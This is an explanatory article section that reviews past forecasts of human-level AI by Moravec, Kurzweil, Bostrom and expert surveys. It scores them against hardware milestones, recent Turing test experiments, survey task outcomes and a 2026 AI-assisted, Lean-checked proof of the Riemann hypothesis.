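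### Uncertainty and revision

Moravec gave no probabilities, but he revised his hardware forecast openly. Between 1974 and the late 1990s, his date moved from about 1984 to about 2030, some 46 years later, and his 2004 account makes it possible to work out why. In 1974 he had found that the price of transistors was falling a hundredfold every decade, or halving about every 18 months. His estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold between the two forecasts, which accounts for ten years at that rate. The price he assumed for the machine fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000, which accounts for another 32 years if the earlier price was $3 billion.

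Most of the delay therefore came from Moravec changing his mind about what anyone would pay for a computer, and comparatively little from what he learned about the brain. He revised the date again in 2009, when, according to Muehlhauser, he thought a $1,000 computer equal to the brain was 20 to 30 years away, between 2029 and 2039.

Kurzweil also gave no probabilities, and he did not move his date. Asked in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (O'Keefe, 2013) how long it would take to build a working artificial brain, he said, "I've consistently said 2029". He had halved his main estimate of the brain's computing power between 2001 and 2005, but his method gave him little reason to change the forecast, because one doubling of computing power takes about a year. He had no comparable calculation for the progress of brain science, so it is hard to say what evidence would have made him choose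 2028 or 2035.

FHI's researchers did more to show their uncertainty. Bostrom calculated a range of hardware dates from different assumptions and later gave a probability for superintelligence. The polls asked for three dates, and Müller and Bostrom worded their questions so that others could compare the answers with earlier and later surveys. The median answers can still make the experts seem more certain than they were. The most-cited authors' median dates for a 10 and a 90 per cent chance of HLMI were 2024 and 2070, only 46 years apart, but individual answers varied far more widely.

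At MIRI, Yudkowsky brought his expected date forward from 2021 to about 2008 within five years, and later stopped naming years. This avoided false precision but left readers with little to check. Muehlhauser, who had left MIRI by 2015, was 70 per cent confident that HLMI was between 10 and 120 years away (2025 to 2135). That range is more than twice as wide as the gap between the most-cited authors' 10 and 90 per cent dates, although that gap is an 80 per cent interval and so should be wider.

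He called even this estimate unstable. He expected that if he forgot it and had to answer again, he might well say 15 to 90 years. He had sometimes persuaded other forecasters to change an assumption, such as how much past failures should count against new predictions, but they rarely changed their dates. He concluded that their dates might never have depended on those assumptions, and that the same could be true of his own.

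## How the forecasts had fared by late 2026

The hardware forecasts are the easiest to score, because most of their dates have passed and manufacturers publish the speeds of their machines. But the result depends on which operations one counts. Moravec counted instructions on an ordinary processor, while supercomputer rankings count arithmetic on 64-bit numbers. Makers of graphics cards usually quote speeds for 32-bit numbers, and AI programs mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which chips can process several times faster.

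### Machines with the speed of a brain

In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to perform 10¹³ operations per second before 2010. Virginia Tech reached that speed in 2003 by linking 1,100 Apple desktop computers, at a cost of about $5 million. Supercomputers passed Bostrom's lower estimate of the brain's power in 2005 and his upper estimate in 2018, and both dates fell within the ranges he had calculated.

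Home computers also met Moravec's dates, if one counts graphics cards, which do the same simple calculation on many numbers at once. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, a $700 card, exceeded 10¹³ operations per second in 2017. Microsoft's Xbox Series X, a complete $500 machine, did so in 2020.

| Forecast | Forecast date | Reached | Operations counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1988): 10¹³ in a 10-million-dollar supercomputer | Before 2010 | 2003 | 64-bit |
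| Moravec (1988): 10¹³ for 1,000 dollars | By 2030 | 2017 | 32-bit |
| Bostrom (1998): 10¹⁴ in a supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | 2005 | 64-bit |
| Bostrom (1998): 10¹⁷ in a supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | 2018 | 64-bit |
| Moravec (1998): 10¹⁴ in a home computer | Before 2030 | 2018 | 16-bit |
| Kurzweil (2001): 2 × 10¹⁶ for 1,000 dollars | About 2023 | Not by 2025 | Any |

The 2018 date for 10¹⁴ calculations per second is generous, because Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti, which started at about $1,000, reaches that speed only when multiplying grids of 16-bit numbers, the main calculation in a neural network. The first graphics card to reach it in 32-bit arithmetic came out in January 2025 and cost $2,000.

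It seems fair to count graphics cards when judging whether Moravec's home computer has arrived, because he derived his figure from detecting edges and movement in images, the sort of repetitive work that these cards do well. Without them, one could say that it has not arrived. A desktop processor with 16 cores, each running at 5 billion cycles a second and completing four instructions per cycle, performs 3.2 × 10¹¹ instructions per second, or 320,000 MIPS. This is about 1/300 of the 100 million MIPS he wanted.

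Moravec did worse on memory. In 1988 he expected a computer with the power of a brain to need 100 terabits (12.5 terabytes), and in 1998 he expected it to need 100 million megabytes (100 terabytes). The 2,000-dollar card of 2025 has 32 gigabytes, about 1/400 of the smaller figure and 1/3,000 of the larger. His ratio of one megabyte of memory per MIPS does not hold for the chips that run AI.

Computer hardware missed Kurzweil's forecast even by the most generous measure. The RTX 5080, a 1,000-dollar graphics card from early 2025, performs about 5.6 × 10¹³ operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic, roughly 1/350 of what he expected at that price by about 2023. Nvidia's highest figure for the card, 1.8 × 10¹⁵, is still only about 1/11 of what he expected, and it counts operations on 4-bit numbers and assumes that half of those numbers are zeros the chip can skip.

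### What people would pay for

Moravec based his dates on the price of home computers because he thought nobody would spend 20 million dollars to imitate one person. AI companies have spent far more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost over 100 million dollars. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI linked 100,000 Nvidia processors to train its models. At roughly 30,000 dollars each, the processors would cost about 3 billion dollars. Together they can perform about 10²⁰ 16-bit operations per second, a million times Moravec's figure for the brain.

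Companies pay this because they train a model once and sell its use to millions of people. Moravec had imagined much the same for robots but did not change his assumption about price.

Correcting that assumption would have made Moravec's forecast worse. Hardware with the power he attributed to the brain was available in 2005 to anyone with enough money, and he expected software to follow fairly closely. Human-level AI did not follow, because nobody knew how to program it. The 2005 hardware was also too slow for the methods that later worked. Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take a computer running at 10¹⁴ operations per second more than 6,000 years. Moravec was therefore right that AI researchers were short of computing power, but he estimated only the amount needed to run a mind and left out the much larger amount needed to train one.

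### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Stuart Armstrong assessed Kurzweil's track record using the many statements about 2009 and 2019 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. For 2009 he separated out 172 predictions and asked volunteers to rate each one as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or undecided. According to his *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), 42 per cent of the ratings from nine volunteers he recruited directly were "true" or "weakly true", and 46 per cent were "false" or "weakly false". Volunteers from a site called Youtopia were harsher, with 30 and 57 per cent.

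Kurzweil's own count was 127 correct out of 147, or 86 per cent. Some of the gap must come from vague wording, which an author will read more kindly than a stranger does. Kurzweil also seems to have divided the text into predictions differently. Armstrong's list, for example, has separate entries for intelligent roads being in use for long-distance travel and for local roads remaining "predominantly conventional". One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, although the second is only a prediction that something will not change. Readers suggested that the gap may also arise because volunteers did not know about technology that already existed.

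Such a percentage is hard to interpret. Many of the predictions are correlated, so a forecaster who is right about the speed of chips can get several of them right as a result. The volunteers did not rate how surprising each prediction had been in 1999, and no other forecaster's list from that year was available for comparison. Armstrong thought even 30 per cent was much better than chance, but a reader who asked what the chance rate was was told that nobody had a decent way to establish it.

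Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019. He listed 105 statements, and 34 of the 46 volunteers returned ratings, 3,078 in all. Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions were considerably less accurate than his ten-year ones.

| Rating | Share of ratings for 2019 |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | About 50% |

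The volunteers who rated each statement agreed unanimously on only five, and they judged all five false. Several of Kurzweil's failed predictions concerned virtual reality. Armstrong had asked for ratings of the world as it stood in 2019. The date mattered more than he can have expected, because Kurzweil had predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place at a distance, and within months a pandemic made both true for reasons unrelated to his argument.

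One reader of the earlier results noticed in 2020 that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had predicted software much better. Chips were still made of silicon, not carbon nanotubes, while neural networks, speech recognition and translation apps had come into wide use, some only in the previous few years. Armstrong suggested scoring Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 again in 2029, to see whether he was ten years early, and in 2039, to see whether he expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does.

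### Turing tests since 2024

Kurzweil's software date may hold for the Turing test, although his hardware date failed. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have run the most careful experiments. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) describes an early one, in which each judge talked for five minutes with a single partner, either a person or a machine. Judges took GPT-4 for a person 54 per cent of the time and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 22 per cent. They correctly identified real people more often than they mistook GPT-4 for one, so GPT-4 had not matched human performance.

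*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used the three-player form of Turing's original game. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and after five minutes had to choose which was the person. If the machine were indistinguishable from a person, judges would choose it half the time. The judges and their human partners were 126 university students and 158 people recruited online.

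The machines' success depended heavily on their instructions. Some were told only that they were taking part in a Turing test. Others were also told to play an introverted young person familiar with internet culture and slang. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports a later run with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations, in which the language models again played a character.

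| Machine | 5 minutes, no character | 5 minutes, with character | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 38% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | – | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | – | 17% |

Each figure is the share of games in which the judge chose the machine as the human. GPT-4.5 met Turing's pass mark of 30 per cent even when it was not given a character to play, so his conjecture about the year 2000 came true roughly 25 years late.

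Winning a Turing test does not require much of the intelligence Turing had in mind. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA but did no better when it had no character to play. Judges tended to pick as human a partner who made typing errors or did not know things. Bergen concludes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". He also observes that the models could seem human when told how, but were not as good at working it out for themselves.

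### Why the bet is still open

None of these results settles Kurzweil's bet with Kapor, which runs to the end of 2029. The bet's interviews last two hours each, 24 times as long as a five-minute game in which the judge splits the time between two partners. *A Wager on the Turing Test* also requires at least three trials in a session, or at least 72 hours of interviews.

The committee may also choose much better judges than students and paid volunteers. The students were slightly better at spotting machines than the people recruited online, perhaps because they could ask each other about the campus, and an expert would know more revealing questions. More time alone may help less than Kapor would hope, since judges chose LLaMa as the human in 56 per cent of games whether they had five minutes or fifteen. But nobody has shown that judges would do no better with two hours, when a machine has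 far more chances to contradict its invented life story.

If each of the bet's judges had the same 59 per cent chance of taking the machine for a person that GPT-5 achieved in fifteen minutes, the chance of its fooling at least two of the three, as it must, would be

0.59³ + 3 × 0.59² × 0.41 ≈ 0.63.

A machine that usually wins the short game could easily fail a trial under the bet's rules, because it would also have to rank well enough against the three human foils.

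The experiments do weaken Kapor's argument that a machine without a body could never learn enough about human experience. Most judges asked the kinds of questions he recommended, about daily life, opinions and feelings, and the machines had learned to answer them largely from text. Kurzweil had expected machines to learn a great deal by reading, but he had also expected the software to come from copying the brain's design, and these models were not built that way.

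An early result may be hard to get, because any committee member who calls for a session before the final one in 2029 must find the money for it, and the Long Now Foundation need not hold more than two. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) records that, after the Eugene Goostman chatbot, Kurzweil expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 524 forecasters answered *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), and at one point they gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning. Another group there put the first pass of a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test in April 2029, with a range from September 2026 to December 2033. Both forecasts are some months old, but they favour Kurzweil.

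### The tasks in the 2016 survey

The AI researchers whom Grace and her colleagues surveyed in 2016 also forecast when AI would be able to do particular tasks, and it has done several of them earlier than they predicted. The dates below are the years by which they thought AI had a 50% chance of succeeding.

| Task | Date given in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Missed; robots shown in 2024 and 2025 were slower |
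| Write simple programs in Python | 2024 | Met in 2021 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Met for widely spoken languages by about 2023 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | Met by 2023 |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Partly met; driverless trucks on some Texas highways since 2025 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Met in 2025 |
| Work as a surgeon | 2053 | Not met |
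| Routinely produce theorems worthy of top journals | 2059 | Partly met in 2026 |

In 2021, OpenAI's Codex wrote short programs from written descriptions. In 2023, GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, got the highest grade on the AP US History exam, which includes essays. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam mathematics exam, on which the best student scored 90.

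The respondents' predicted dates were therefore a few years too late for writing and programming, too early for laundry, and 25 years too late for competition mathematics. The last task in the table is harder to judge because it includes choosing the theorems as well as proving them, and in the 2026 results people had usually supplied the question.

The experts also got the order wrong. They expected a robot to fold laundry 28 years before a machine could match the best Putnam entrants, but the Putnam milestone came first. Moravec's picture of a rising flood, with theorem proving in the foothills and hand-eye coordination on the peaks, was a better guide to the order than the experts' median forecast. It was less accurate about conversation, because he had put social interaction on the peaks too.

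These are a few of the survey's 32 tasks, and the wording of some leaves room for argument. But they show that some of its forecasts were too early and others too late, so moving every date earlier would not have corrected it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics tests a different claim, that nobody can forecast an insight. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala asked how anyone would estimate the time needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. They wrote that mathematicians seldom predicted when a problem would be solved, and that the hypothesis's age suggested it "probably isn't right on the cusp of being solved". Any forecast would need much larger error bars than one for work that requires only money and effort. A proof came in 2026, fourteen years after they raised the question.

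Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero has a real part between 0 and 1, and Riemann conjectured that the real part is always one half. If so, the number of primes below any limit stays very close to a simple estimate.

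There was little warning of the proof in the months before it. In August 2026 Anthropic published a result about the zeta function that its model Claude had found after being asked to attempt the Riemann hypothesis itself. Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". A proof in October established a weaker statement, that the zeros keep a fixed distance from the edge of the strip where they can lie. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts managed to work through that argument, and one called its implications "staggering".

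Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He had found it with Claude and written it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The check guarantees only that the code proves the theorem stated in it. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) pointed out the same day that experts still had to make sure this was the right theorem.

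They did so within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools compared the theorem with the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard library, which specialists had already vetted. Several separately written programs then checked the proof. Two of them have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, which deals with the worry that the code might exploit a flaw in Lean itself.

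Armstrong and Sotala were right that the date was unpredictable, since informed people could not foresee the proof three months ahead. Their hint about the problem's age was less useful. One crude rule treats the moment of the forecast as a random point in the time the problem stays unsolved. By that rule, a problem open for 153 years has a chance of 14 ÷ (153 + 14), or about 8 per cent, of being solved within the next 14. That is low but far from negligible, and the rule ignores any change in how people search for proofs. The paper's other example, the computer science question of whether P equals NP, was still open in September 2026.

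The proof also makes it harder to separate work from insight. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might combine, and he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine contrasted these months of guided work with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. If companies can get useful ideas by running a model on thousands of problems, the total number of discoveries may become as predictable as other work, while the date of any particular discovery stays hard to predict.

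### Which definitions have machines met?

By late 2026 AI models could converse, write software and prove new theorems, but whether they had reached human level still depended on the definition.

| Definition | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Turing: deceive an average interrogator 30 per cent of the time in five minutes | Met |
| Kapor and Kurzweil: pass two-hour interviews and a ranking | Not met |
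| Sandberg and Bostrom: substitute for people in "virtually all cognitive tasks" | Disputed |
| AGI-09: do Nobel-quality science | Disputed |
| Müller and Bostrom: do "most human professions" as well as a typical person | Not met on the usual reading |
| Muehlhauser: do 95 per cent of occupations | Not met |
| Grace and colleagues: do every task better and more cheaply | Not met |
| Bostrom: surpass the best people in practically every field | Not met |

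The dispute over cognitive tasks is about what counts as a "substitute". Judging by Alpöge's proof and the Turing test, the machines of 2026 could do a very large share of intellectual tasks at or above the human level, but they did not replace the person who decides what to do next, so the definition was probably not yet met. Few people could have contributed what Claude did to the proof, which supports the view that machines had met the definition. But Alpöge directed the work for months, and no machine did his part. The models in the Turing test likewise needed a person to write their character.

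In the same case, people disagree about whether the machine did the Nobel-quality work. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but the proof is plainly of that standard. The participants at AGI-09 gave such work an even chance by 2045 but did not specify how much help the machine could have.

Machines have not met Müller and Bostrom's definition, mainly because of physical work. No machine does the whole job of a typical nurse, plumber or cook. Machines still fall short of most professions even if each profession can have its own program and is defined narrowly, though by that standard they could be said to have mastered many desk jobs. The other definitions are stricter and remain unmet for the same reason, and Grace's also requires the machine to be cheaper than a person.

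Several of the forecast dates have passed. Simon's machines did not arrive within the twenty years he predicted, Good's ultraintelligent machine did not arrive in the twentieth century, and the Singularity did not come in Yudkowsky's range of 2008 to 2015. HLMI did not arrive by 2022, but respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey had given it only a 10 per cent chance of doing so. Moravec's dates for minds, Bostrom's 2033 and Kurzweil's 2045 are still in the future.

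Current median forecasts for the unmet definitions range from 2033 for AGI on Metaculus to 2050 for non-physical work among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. The 2023 survey's median for every task is 2047. At one point forecasters on Metaculus also put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96 per cent. One respondent to FHI's 2011 poll expected human-level AI within five years of AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones. If Alpöge's proof counts as that milestone, despite his part in it, that would mean human-level AI by 2031.
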